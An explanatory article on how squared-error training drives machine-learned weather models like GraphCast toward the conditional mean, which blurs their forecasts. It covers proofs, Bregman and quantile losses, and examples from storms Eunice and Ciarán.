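# Squared-error training, the conditional mean and blurred forecasts

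## How weather forecasts are made, trained and scored

Squared error, a standard measure of how wrong a numerical prediction is, is the square of the difference between the prediction and what happened. A model trained to minimize average squared error learns to predict the average of the outcomes that could follow from its input. That is often a sensible prediction, but if the possible outcomes differ a lot, their average may be something that never happens. An average of many different maps is also smoother than any of them. The resulting loss of detail, called blurring, is well documented in machine-learned weather models. In the 2020s, these models overtook the leading physics-based forecasts on the usual error scores, but their maps lost the fine detail of real weather.

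### Stepping equations forward

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A computer applies the equations of motion to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, then repeats the process from that new state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading models of this kind. The model's time step is 450 seconds, according to McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of forecast models from eleven institutions. A ten-day forecast therefore takes 1,920 steps.

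The equations cover only processes large enough for the grid to represent. ECMWF's grid points are about 9 km apart, so a single cloud or a patch of turbulence is too small, and the model estimates its effect on temperature, moisture and wind with a simplified rule. The starting state is also an estimate, which ECMWF makes by combining millions of observations with a short forecast from a slightly earlier time, a procedure called data assimilation.

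### Fitting a model to past weather

A purely learned model is a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, and contains no equations of motion. Its developers tune the formula's numbers until, given the weather at a past moment, it outputs something close to the weather that followed.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, has the usual set-up. It is a network with 36.7 million adjustable numbers (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). It takes the present state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 values at each of about a million grid points, which are about 28 km apart at the equator. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as new input, which is called a rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and runs in under a minute on one specialised chip. ECMWF's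 system needs about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores, though it works on a finer grid.

The past weather usually comes from ERA5, a reanalysis. Nobody measured the wind over the middle of the Pacific every hour for decades, so ECMWF fills such gaps by running historical observations through one fixed version of its forecasting system, which dates from 2016 according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis*. ECMWF describes the result as an hourly record from January 1940 to the present on a 31 km grid. Most current learned weather models were trained on ERA5, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), and five of the six in *WP-MIP* used it.

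ERA5 can underestimate extreme winds. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that it gives a maximum gust of 32.7 m/s for the windstorm Egon of January 2017, where instruments recorded 40.6 m/s. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore also underestimate Egon's maximum gust. ERA5's successor, ERA6, uses a 14 km grid and gives 38.7 m/s, but its first data are not expected until towards the end of 2027.

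Training also needs a number that rates each attempt. This number is the loss. If the model forecasts a wind of 12 m/s and ERA5 has 10 m/s, the squared error is 4; an error twice as large costs 16. For one forecast step over *N* grid points, GraphCast's loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} s_j\,w_j\,a_i\,(\hat{x}_{i,j}-x_{i,j})^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{i,j}$ is the forecast of variable *j* at point *i* and $x_{i,j}$ is the ERA5 value. The factor $s_j$ scales each variable by how much it normally changes in six hours, which makes kelvins and metres per second comparable. The factor $a_i$ accounts for the area of the grid cell. The developers chose the weights $w_j$, and these favour the denser air lower down. Among the surface variables, temperature has a weight of 1.0 and each component of the wind only 0.1.

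For the first 300,000 adjustments of the network, Lam and colleagues scored a single six-hour step. Over the last 11,000, they lengthened the rollout from 2 steps to 12, so the loss also counted errors up to three days ahead. All six learned models in *WP-MIP* also used mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences. This kind of loss compares the forecast with ERA5 point by point and has no separate term for whether the whole map looks like realistic weather.

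### One starting state, many futures

Every model's forecast starts from a state that nobody knows exactly, and the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start can grow until they dominate. ECMWF's *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts* illustrates this with a sum that can be done on a pocket calculator. It takes a number between −2 and 2, squares it, subtracts 2, and keeps applying the same rule to the result. Starting from 0.4 and from 0.4001 gives nearly the same sequence at first, and the tenth numbers are −1.68 and −1.70, but the fifteenth are 1.86 and 0.70. The rule involves no chance, so the divergence comes entirely from a difference of one part in 4,000 at the start.

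ECMWF estimates that incomplete and unevenly spread observations of the atmosphere limit detailed prediction in practice to about a week ahead. A gridded state also omits anything smaller than the grid spacing, so two real atmospheres could match the same grid values and still develop differently. One input is therefore consistent with many possible futures, some more likely than others. The predictive distribution is the full set of these futures with their probabilities.

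A deterministic forecast gives a single future state for each starting state. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes an ensemble of 51 members, made up of a control run from the best available estimate of the starting state and 50 runs with slightly altered starting states and models. The spread among the members indicates how uncertain the forecast is, and their average is the ensemble mean. GraphCast is deterministic. ECMWF's own learned system, AIFS, entered service as a single forecast in February 2025 and gained an ensemble version that July, according to ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction*.

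### Means, variances and scores

Suppose a storm will pass over a coastal station tomorrow with probability 0.2. The wind there will be 30 m/s if it does and 10 m/s if it doesn't. These two outcomes and their probabilities form a probability distribution. Its mean, the sum of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 m/s, which is not one of the two possible wind speeds. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 8 m/s.

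The expected loss of a forecast is its average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A forecast of 12 m/s has a squared error of 4 if the storm misses and 324 if it hits, so its expected squared error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 324 = 68.

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignores the size of the swings. If the wind on three days is 10, 20 and 30 m/s and the forecasts are 18, 20 and 22 m/s, the correlation is 1, even though the forecasts vary only a fifth as much as the wind. If the same forecasts came in the order 20, 18, 22, the correlation would be 0.5.

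To score a model over many forecasts, meteorologists usually take the square root of the mean squared error, the RMSE, which has the same units as the variable. Errors of 1 and 7 m/s have a mean square of 25 m²/s² and an RMSE of 5 m/s. Their plain average is 4 m/s. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives more weight to the larger error.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times (how far ahead a forecast is for). GraphCast had the lower RMSE in 90.3% of the 1,380 comparisons. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training loss had the least weight. The developers checked GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the starting states of later HRES runs, so neither model had an error at hour zero.

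GraphCast was trained on squared error and then evaluated on the same measure. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call the advantage that learned models gain in this way significant "but potentially superficial".

### Splitting a map by scale

RMSE reduces the errors across a map to one number, so it cannot show whether they are in the large features or the small ones. To distinguish them, meteorologists separate the map into patterns of different sizes. Any field on the globe is a sum of smooth wave patterns called spherical harmonics, much as a chord is a sum of pure tones. Each pattern has a total wavenumber, which is higher for finer patterns. Its wavelength is approximately the Earth's circumference, 40,000 km, divided by that number.

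Wavenumber 5 corresponds to a wavelength of 8,000 km, the size of the large bends in the jet stream, and wavenumber 250 to 160 km, roughly the size of the belt of strongest wind inside a storm. The grid limits how short a wave can be, since a wave needs at least two grid spacings. On GraphCast's quarter-degree grid, the shortest wave is about 56 km at the equator. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) relies on a smaller version of GraphCast with a 1° grid, and limits its conclusions to large weather systems for this reason.

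The power spectrum of a field is its variance split up by wavenumber. Suppose a wind field consists of two waves, a broad one that swings 10 m/s either side of the average and a fine one that swings 1 m/s. A wave's variance is half the square of its swing, so the broad wave contributes 50 m²/s² and the fine one 0.5 m²/s². Removing the fine wave would erase every small feature but leave 99% of the variance.

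Real spectra also have most of their energy at large scales. In the physics-based models in *WP-MIP*, the energy of winds at the height of the jet stream mostly falls with the cube of the wavenumber, so each doubling of wavenumber leaves an eighth of the energy. A forecast can therefore lose most of its strength at small scales with little change in its total variance.

### Storm Eunice

Storm Eunice crossed southern England on 18 February 2022. A gust of 55 m/s at the Needles, off the Isle of Wight, broke the English record, and the storm killed four people in the UK and Ireland and cut power to more than a million homes (Volonté, Gray and colleagues, 2023, *Strong surface winds in Storm Eunice. Part 1*). *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) maps the winds at 00 UTC that day next to GraphCast's forecast from 3.5 days earlier.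 The forecast storm is too weak and its wind field is too smooth.

That forecast started from the weather of 14 February, two days before Eunice formed, when many versions of the storm were still possible. Eunice began as a weak low in the Atlantic, west of the Azores, and then deepened explosively. Its central pressure fell by 27 hPa in the twelve hours before the time on the map.

Physics-based models faced the same uncertainty, but they produced a sharp, violent storm and got some of its details wrong. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, issued its first wind warning for the 18th on 14 February. Volonté and colleagues judge its forecasts very good for the storm as a whole but still quite uncertain about the location and strength of winds at scales of 20 to 200 km. Three and five days ahead, its global model predicted winds above 50 m/s about 1.5 km up, stronger than in its later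 forecasts. At ECMWF, Hewson, Tsonevsky and colleagues found in *Wind gust predictions for storm Eunice* that even close to the event, HRES gusts over southern England were generally a few metres per second too strong.

Subich and colleagues give no wind speeds for this storm, and one storm is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. For Storm Ciarán, in November 2023, *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) reports that four learned models forecast peak winds of 25 to 26 m/s, against 30 m/s in ERA5. Such a shortfall can lead to a proportionally larger underestimate of damage, because damage estimates often rise with the cube of the gust speed above some threshold.

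The learned models that weather services contributed to *WP-MIP* in 2026 are highly accurate at ten days but still produce unphysically smooth maps. Lam and colleagues had already argued in the GraphCast paper that a squared-error loss encourages a model to blur its forecast when the outcome is uncertain, and that the equations behind HRES do not blur in this way. If that is right, the blurring that removes detail also accounts for part of the low error.

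## Why the lowest squared error belongs to the conditional mean

At the coastal station in the earlier example, the wind will be 30 m/s with probability 0.2 and otherwise 10 m/s. Forecasting the likelier outcome, 10 m/s, gives an expected squared error of 80, and forecasting 30 m/s gives 320. Forecasting the probability-weighted mean, 14 m/s, gives 64, and every other forecast gives a higher error.

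The same holds for any outcomes and any probabilities. Let *X* be the input, such as the present state of the atmosphere, and *Y* the outcome. A model is a rule *f* that turns the input into a forecast *f*(*X*). The conditional mean, written E[*Y*|*X*], is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given the input. No rule has a lower expected squared error than the one that always returns the conditional mean.

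### The proof

Write *m*(*X*) for the conditional mean, then subtract it from the error and add it back:

$$Y-f(X)=\big(Y-m(X)\big)+\big(m(X)-f(X)\big)$$

The error now has two parts: the distance of the outcome from the mean, and the distance of the mean from the forecast. Squaring and averaging gives

$$E\big(Y-f\big)^2=E\big(Y-m\big)^2+2\,E\big[(Y-m)(m-f)\big]+E\big(m-f\big)^2$$

The middle term, the cross term, is zero. To see why, hold the input fixed. Both *m* and *f* are then fixed numbers, so their difference can move outside the average, which leaves (*m* − *f*) × E[*Y* − *m*|*X*]. Outcomes lie above and below their own mean by amounts that cancel, so E[*Y* − *m*|*X*] is zero. The product is therefore zero for every input, and also on average over all inputs. What remains is

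$$E\big(Y-f(X)\big)^2=E\,\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)+E\big(E[Y|X]-f(X)\big)^2$$

Var(*Y*|*X*) is the conditional variance, the variance of the outcomes possible given the input. It doesn't contain *f*, so the choice of rule can't change it. The other term is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast equals the conditional mean for every input that can occur. For the earlier forecast of 12 m/s at the coastal station, the formula gives 64 + (14 − 12)² = 68.

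Chang (2008), in *Understanding Conditional Expectation via Vector Projection*, goes through these steps for a single quantity. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, had already applied them to neural networks with many outputs. Bishop also pointed out that the error remaining after ideal training equals the average variance of the outcomes around their conditional mean.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates the formula with a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. It compares three forecasters by mean squared error. The first knew the process behind the data and always forecast the conditional mean, with an error of 5.07. The second forecast 5 every day and had an error of 22.73, and the third forecast 0.05 every day and had an error of 7.61. The errors of the two constant forecasts exceed the first forecaster's by 17.66 and 2.54,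 which are approximately their average squared distances from the conditional mean.

The proof requires the rule to use only *X*. If information about the future leaked into the forecast, *m* − *f* could be correlated with *Y* − *m*. The cross term could then take either sign, as Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. The conditional mean is therefore the best forecast only among those that use the same input. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) include this restriction in their formal definition in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*. A more informative input, such as a more accurate starting state, rules out some possible futures and lowers the minimum error. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes the target of squared-error training as "the average of the outcomes it cannot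 tell apart".

### A right angle

The proof also has a geometric interpretation, in which Chang treats uncertain quantities as vectors. The squared length of a vector *Z* is E[*Z*²], and two vectors *Z* and *W* are at right angles if E[*ZW*] = 0.

All the forecasts that can be calculated from *X* form a flat surface in this space, because adding two of them or rescaling one gives another forecast of the same kind. The outcome *Y* usually lies off the surface, since *X* doesn't fully determine it. The distance from *Y* to a forecast is the forecast's RMSE. The conditional mean is the point on the surface closest to *Y*, and the line from *Y* to it meets the surface at a right angle. Mathematicians call this point the projection of *Y* onto the surface.

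The error formula is Pythagoras's theorem, with the vanishing cross term corresponding to the right angle. At the coastal station, the root-mean-square distance between the outcome and the conditional mean is 8 m/s. A forecast 2 m/s from the conditional mean therefore has a root-mean-square error of √(8² + 2²) = √68, or about 8.2 m/s.

The right angle also means that the errors of the conditional mean are uncorrelated with anything calculable from the input. If a model's winds were usually too weak when the pressure to the west was low, its developers could reduce the error by adding a correction based on that pressure. When the forecast is already the conditional mean, no correction calculated from the input can reduce its average squared error.

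### From one number to a whole map

GraphCast's loss sums squared errors over every variable and grid point. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected loss is the sum of the expected squared errors. Each expected squared error is lowest when the forecast for that variable at that point is its conditional mean. If the model is flexible enough to set every number separately, the map with the lowest expected loss has the conditional mean for every variable at every point.

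Multiplying a term by a positive weight changes how much it contributes to the loss, but not where its minimum lies. GraphCast's low weight on the surface wind therefore leaves the ideal wind forecast unchanged. The weights matter in practice because a network can't bring every term to its minimum, and a larger weight on a variable directs more of the training towards it. The argument also applies to a loss that averages over several lead times, like the version of GraphCast's loss in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*.

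The weights must not depend on the outcome, however. Gneiting proved that if a weight *w*(*Y*) multiplies the squared error, the best forecast becomes E[*Y w*(*Y*)] / E[*w*(*Y*)]. If developers emphasised storms by weighting each squared error by the wind speed that occurred, the best forecast for the coastal station would rise from 14 m/s to 260/14, or 18.6 m/s. This weighting has the same effect as overstating the probability of strong winds.

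### The missing variance

The error formula also shows how much an ideal model's forecasts vary. Take the simplest possible rule, which ignores the input and always forecasts the long-term average E[*Y*]. Its expected squared error is, by definition, the variance of *Y*. Its average squared distance from the conditional mean is the variance of the conditional mean, because the conditional mean also averages E[*Y*] over all inputs. Putting both into the formula gives

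$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y|X]\big)+E\,\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)$$

Var(*Y*) is the variance of the weather, and Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) is the variance of the ideal forecasts across starting states. The difference, E Var(*Y*|*X*), is the variance missing from the forecasts because it cannot be predicted from the input. It equals the ideal model's mean squared error.

Suppose half the days in a season are like the one at the coastal station, and the wind is certain to be 10 m/s on the other half. The ideal forecast is 14 m/s on the uncertain days and 10 m/s on the rest, so the forecasts have a variance of 4. The conditional variance is 64 on the uncertain days and 0 on the rest, so it averages 32. The wind itself is 30 m/s on a tenth of all days and 10 m/s otherwise, so its variance is 36, the sum of 4 and 32. The standard deviation is 2 m/s for the forecasts and 6 m/s for the wind.

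The identity also applies to each of the waves that make up a map. The finest waves generally become unpredictable soonest. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, state that at each total wavenumber, the power missing from the ideal forecast equals the unpredictable variance. The identity requires an average over starting states, which their formula leaves out.

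Predictability has a similar effect on forecasts in finance. Wan and colleagues applied ready-made forecasting models to the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks, and the forecasts were almost flat, close to zero. When they switched to the same stocks' trading volume, which is much easier to predict, most of the flatness disappeared. If the predictable part of a quantity has a hundredth of the variance of the unpredictable part, the ideal forecasts have about a tenth of the outcomes' standard deviation. Some of the models were trained with losses other than squared error, so the experiment is better evidence about predictability than about squared error.

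### One storm, three towns

A storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of three towns, A, B or C, and leave the other two dry. Each town has a one-in-three chance of getting the rain, so the conditional mean is 3.3 mm in each. The table compares this forecast with two alternatives by total squared error across the three towns.

| Forecast for A, B, C (mm) | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Storm hits C | Expected |
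|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 133.3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A forecaster who names one town has a one-in-three chance of being exactly right. If the storm hits another town, the squared error is 100 at the named town, which stayed dry, plus 100 at the town that got the rain. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. On average, naming a town scores worse than forecasting no rain at all, even though one of the towns is certain to get rain. Forecasting the mean has half the expected squared error of naming a town.

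The mean forecast gets the total right, at 10 mm, but the squares of its values add up to only 33.3, compared with 100 for the real rainfall. By the variance identity, the missing 66.7 equals the forecast's expected squared error. The remaining 33.3 comes entirely from the average rainfall, so as a map the forecast shows no differences between towns.

If each town instead has its own storm, independent of the others, with a one-in-three chance of 10 mm, all three towns might flood, or none. The mean forecast is still 3.3 mm in each town, and its total expected squared error is still 66.7. The two cases are very different for an emergency planner, but the ideal forecast is the same. Wan and colleagues prove in general that a loss which adds up separate errors depends only on how forecast and outcome match in each place, not on how the outcomes in different places are related.

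### Averages that never happen

In the original example, 3.3 mm in every town has the lowest expected error of any forecast in the table, but it is certain not to happen. Bishop demonstrated the same problem with a robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. The task was to predict the joint angles that put the hand at a given point. Many points have two solutions, one with the elbow bent up and one with it bent down. These are mirror images, so averaging their angles gives a straight arm, which reaches past the target.

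Even if the mean is a useful forecast, quantities calculated from it can be misleading. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 m/s, from the east or from the west with equal probability. Its eastward component will be −10 or 10 m/s, with a mean of zero, and its northward component will be zero either way. The mean wind therefore has a speed of zero, although the actual speed is certain to be 10 m/s.

Sums and differences don't have this problem, which is why the three-town forecast got the total rainfall right. The bias appears when the calculation is nonlinear, so that the result doesn't change in proportion to the input. The power in the wind, for example, rises with the cube of its speed. At the coastal station, the cube of the mean speed is 2,744, but the mean of the cubes is 6,200. An engineer who estimated average wind power from the mean forecast would get less than half the correct value.

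The 20th Century Reanalysis, a public dataset that reconstructs past weather with an ensemble, contained an error of this kind. Its website offered average wind speeds over the members. Swart reported in *20CR*, a 2013 post on a forum for reanalysis users, that these speeds were calculated from the averaged wind components, when they should have been averages of the members' own speeds. Where members differed in wind direction, their components partly cancelled. Some of the published speeds were too low by more than 3 m/s, or by 50%, and the record also showed unrealistically large trends over time. A staff member at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, agreed that the calculation gave speeds that were too low and said the files would come down.

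Learned weather models usually predict the two horizontal wind components too. The training variables in *FastNet* (2025), which describes one such model, include these components but not the wind speed. If such a model outputs conditional means, wind speeds calculated from them will be too low on average wherever the components are uncertain.

### When training falls short of the mean

The proof shows that the conditional mean is the best possible rule, but a training run may not find it. The proof also requires the outcome to have a finite variance. Otherwise, every forecast has an infinite expected squared error, and none is better than another. Wind, temperature and rainfall have physical limits, so their variances are finite.

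Limited data is a more serious problem. The proof averages over all possible outcomes, but ERA5 contains only one outcome for each starting state, because the global atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state. A network that memorised the whole record could reach zero training loss by reproducing what followed each state, without learning any average. A network learns something close to the conditional mean only if it gives similar forecasts for similar states, and if the record contains enough similar states that developed differently. Bishop notes that developers with limited data therefore have to restrict the network's complexity, which introduces errors of its own. These errors disappear only as the amount of data grows without limit.

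The network must also be flexible enough to represent the conditional mean. If it isn't, ideal training would produce the function closest to the conditional mean, in average squared distance, among those the network can represent, because the unpredictable variance in the error formula is the same for every rule. Chang works this out for straight lines. If the input is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is always its square, the best straight line is horizontal, at 2/3. The outcome is perfectly predictable, but the forecast never changes, so a flat forecast doesn't always mean the future is uncertain.

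Finally, training has to find the minimum. Garg and colleagues divide a learned weather model's error into parts due to the network's design, the data and loss, and incomplete optimisation. They argue that design now matters less than data and loss, partly because models with very different designs have similar errors. That evidence is indirect, since models that shared a limitation would also have similar errors.

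*Learning to Advect* (2026) reports an experiment which suggests that squared-error training can fail to reach the conditional mean in practice. Two versions of PARADIS, a learned weather model, were trained on a 1° grid and differed only in their loss. One used mean squared error, and the other used a reversed Huber loss, which grows in proportion to small errors and with the square of large ones. Over ten-day forecasts, the reversed Huber version had an equal or lower RMSE, and the clearest gain was in the temperature two metres above the ground after about four days. If squared-error training had produced the conditional mean at every lead time, no other loss could have given a lower RMSE, except by chance in the test sample. The comparison doesn't show whether the data, the network or the optimisation caused the shortfall.

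## Which other losses give the mean, the median or a quantile

Squared error belongs to the Bregman losses, a family of losses whose best forecast is the conditional mean. Under mild conditions, the family contains every loss with this property. Absolute error gives the median instead. A version of absolute error that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently can give any chosen quantile, meaning the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability.

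### Losses that lead to the mean

Each Bregman loss starts from a convex function $\phi$, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. For a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, the loss is

$$L(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\,(y-x)$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. To see the loss on a graph, draw the straight line that touches the curve at the forecast, then measure the gap between line and curve at the outcome. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so the loss is never negative, and a perfect forecast has a loss of zero.

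With $\phi(x)=x^2$, the formula reduces to squared error. With $\phi(x)=x\log x$, it becomes the Kullback-Leibler loss, $y\log(y/x)-y+x$, which suits positive quantities such as counts. With $\phi(x)=-\log x$, it becomes the Itakura-Saito loss, $y/x-\log(y/x)-1$, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. Economists call this loss QLIKE and often use it to compare forecasts of market volatility (Patton, 2019, *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*). Cross-entropy, a common loss for networks that estimate the probability of an event, is another member of this family.

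The table gives the expected loss of four forecasts for the coastal station, where the wind will be 10 m/s with probability 0.8 and 30 m/s with probability 0.2.

| Loss | 10 m/s | 12 m/s | 14 m/s | 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 80 | 68 | 64 | 68 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 2.59 | 2.04 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Itakura-Saito | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Absolute error | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

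The three Bregman losses are all lowest at the mean, 14 m/s. Squared error penalises forecasts of 12 and 16 m/s equally, while the other two penalise 12 m/s more. Patton uses losses like these to show that a lopsided loss need not pull the best forecast away from the mean, contrary to what economists often assume.

Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005) gave a short proof for the whole family in *On the Optimality of Conditional Expectation as a Bregman Predictor*. Hold the input fixed and write *m* for the conditional mean. Averaging the loss over the outcomes gives

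$$E\,L(x,Y)=E\,\phi(Y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\,(m-x)$$

If the forecast is *m* itself, the last term vanishes and the expected loss is $E\,\phi(Y)-\phi(m)$. Subtracting this from the line above leaves

$$E\,L(x,Y)-E\,L(m,Y)=\phi(m)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\,(m-x)=L(x,m)$$

The extra expected loss from forecasting *x* instead of the mean *m* is therefore the Bregman loss between *x* and *m*, which is never negative. If $\phi$ has no straight stretches, the extra loss is zero only when *x* equals *m*. For squared error, it is (*m* − *x*)², as in the earlier proof.

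The argument also works for whole maps, with $\phi$ a function of all the grid values together. If $\phi$ is a weighted sum of the squared amplitudes of the waves that make up the map, the loss is squared error with a separate weight for each wavenumber. A developer could make errors in the finest waves count a hundred times as much, and the ideal forecast would still be the conditional mean. Replacing squared error with another Bregman loss doesn't change the ideal map, so the same small-scale variance is still missing.

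### Why other losses lead elsewhere

Savage proved the converse for single quantities in 1971, showing that if the best forecast under some loss is always the mean, the loss is a Bregman loss. He assumed that the loss is zero for a perfect forecast, is never negative and changes smoothly with the forecast. In *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (1993), Miller, Goodman and Smyth derived equivalent conditions for neural networks whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Banerjee and colleagues extended the converse to several quantities at once, but they also had to assume that the loss changes smoothly with the outcome.

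The main step needs only two possible outcomes, *a* and *b*, with their mean *x* between them. If *x* is the best forecast, the expected loss is flat there, so the slopes of the loss for the two outcomes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. The distances *x* − *a* and *x* − *b* cancel with the same weights, because *x* is the mean. The slope must therefore be the same multiple of the distance for both outcomes. Since *a* and *b* could have been any values on either side of *x*, this multiple can depend on the forecast but not on the outcome:

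$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=h(x)\,(x-y)$$

Adding up these slopes from *y* to *x* gives the Bregman formula, where *h* is the second derivative of $\phi$. If *h* were negative, moving away from the mean would lower the loss, so $\phi$ has to be convex.

Savage also showed that squared error, apart from a constant factor, is the only Bregman loss that depends solely on the difference between forecast and outcome. Other losses that depend only on this difference therefore do not generally have the mean as their ideal forecast. For the coastal station, for example, the forecast that minimizes the expected fourth power of the error is 17.7 m/s. The reversed Huber loss in *Learning to Advect* is another loss of this kind.

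Transforming the data before training changes the target of squared error. For example, training on the logarithm of the wind speed and converting the forecast back would give 12.5 m/s at the coastal station. Forecasts made this way are too low on average whenever the outcome is uncertain.

### When a model cannot reach the mean

The ideal forecast under any Bregman loss is the conditional mean, but a model that cannot produce it may learn a different forecast under each loss. Miller and colleagues proved that such a model gets as close to the conditional mean as it can, as measured by the training loss. This follows from averaging the formula for the extra loss over all inputs.

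In Patton's example, the outcome is the square of the input *X* plus noise, and the forecaster mistakenly fits a straight line. *X* has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Squared error gives the line 2*X*. Two other Bregman losses give *X* + 0.75 and 4*X* − 3. For an input of 3, the conditional mean is 9 and the three lines forecast 6, 3.75 and 9. For an input of 0, the conditional mean is 0 and the forecasts are 0, 0.75 and −3. The steepest line comes from a loss that gives more weight to errors when the forecast is high, so it fits well at 3 and badly at 0.

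*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every Bregman loss is a weighted mixture of elementary losses, each tied to one threshold. The elementary loss for 20 m/s is zero if the forecast and outcome are on the same side of 20 m/s. Otherwise it is the distance between the outcome and 20 m/s. Squared error gives all thresholds the same weight. A developer who cares most about storms could give more weight to high thresholds. An imperfect network would then devote more of its capacity to strong winds, without an incentive to exaggerate them. The ideal forecast for the coastal station would stay at 14 m/s, whereas multiplying each squared error by the observed wind speed raised it to 18.6 m/s.

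The choice of Bregman loss can also change which of two forecasts ranks higher. Patton proved that mean squared error gives the same ranking as every other Bregman loss if the models have the right form, their parameters contain no estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can change. For US inflation, the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts had a lower squared error than a survey of professional forecasters, which had a lower squared error than a survey of consumers. Under Bregman losses that penalised errors in one direction more heavily, the order switched.

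Learned weather models have limited data and imperfect fits, so a model with a lower RMSE does not necessarily score better under other Bregman losses. A forecaster can check whether one model is better under every Bregman loss by comparing the two at each threshold in turn. Delong and Wüthrich note that the condition guaranteeing that one of two well-calibrated forecasts is better under every such loss is very rare in practice.

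### Absolute error and quantile loss

Absolute error is the size of the difference between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. If a forecaster raises *x* slightly, the error grows by that amount when the outcome lies below *x* and shrinks by it when the outcome lies above. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that the outcome is at most *x*. The slope of the expected absolute error is then

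$$F(x)-\big(1-F(x)\big)=2F(x)-1$$

It is zero at the median, where *F*(*x*) = 1/2 and the outcome is as likely to be above *x* as below it. At the coastal station, the median is 10 m/s. If the storm brought winds of 60 m/s instead of 30, the median would still be 10 m/s, but the mean would rise from 14 to 20 m/s.

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, charges different rates for forecasts that are too low and too high. For a chosen level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is

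$$L_\alpha(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-x)&\text{if } y\ge x\\(1-\alpha)\,(x-y)&\text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

The same reasoning gives a slope of $(1-\alpha)F(x)-\alpha(1-F(x))$, which simplifies to $F(x)-\alpha$. The best forecast therefore satisfies

$$F(x)=\alpha$$

and is the $\alpha$-quantile of the predictive distribution. At a level of 0.5, quantile loss is half the absolute error and leads to the median. At 0.9, a forecast that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

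If the outcome has only a few possible values, *F* may jump past $\alpha$ without equalling it. At the coastal station, *F* is 0.8 from 10 m/s up to just below 30 m/s, where it jumps to 1. The slope of the expected 90% quantile loss changes from negative to positive at 30 m/s, so 30 m/s is the best forecast. Its expected loss is 1.6, compared with 3.2 for a forecast of 14 m/s.

Quantiles have their own family of losses. Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) identified it, and Gneiting writes it as

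$$S(x,y)=\big(\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha\big)\big(g(x)-g(y)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)$ is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and *g* is any increasing function. Ordinary quantile loss has *g*(*x*) = *x*. If *g* is the logarithm, the formula amounts to applying quantile loss to logarithms, and the best forecast stays the same. A developer who trains on logarithms therefore changes the target of squared error but not that of absolute error.

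### Matching the score to the forecast

In 1985 Murphy and Daan proposed giving forecasters an instruction, such as "forecast the mean", and using a score consistent with it, meaning that following the instruction gives the best expected result. Bregman losses are consistent for the mean, and Gneiting's formula gives the scores that are consistent for a quantile. A score is strictly consistent if only the requested quantity is optimal. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) liken such a score to a "truth serum" in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*.

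In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, a mismatch between forecast and loss changed which of three forecasters ranked first. The one who always gave the conditional mean had the lowest squared error. On absolute error, the one who always said 0.05 came first with an average of 0.96, while the one who gave the mean scored 0.97 and the one who always said 5 scored 4.35.

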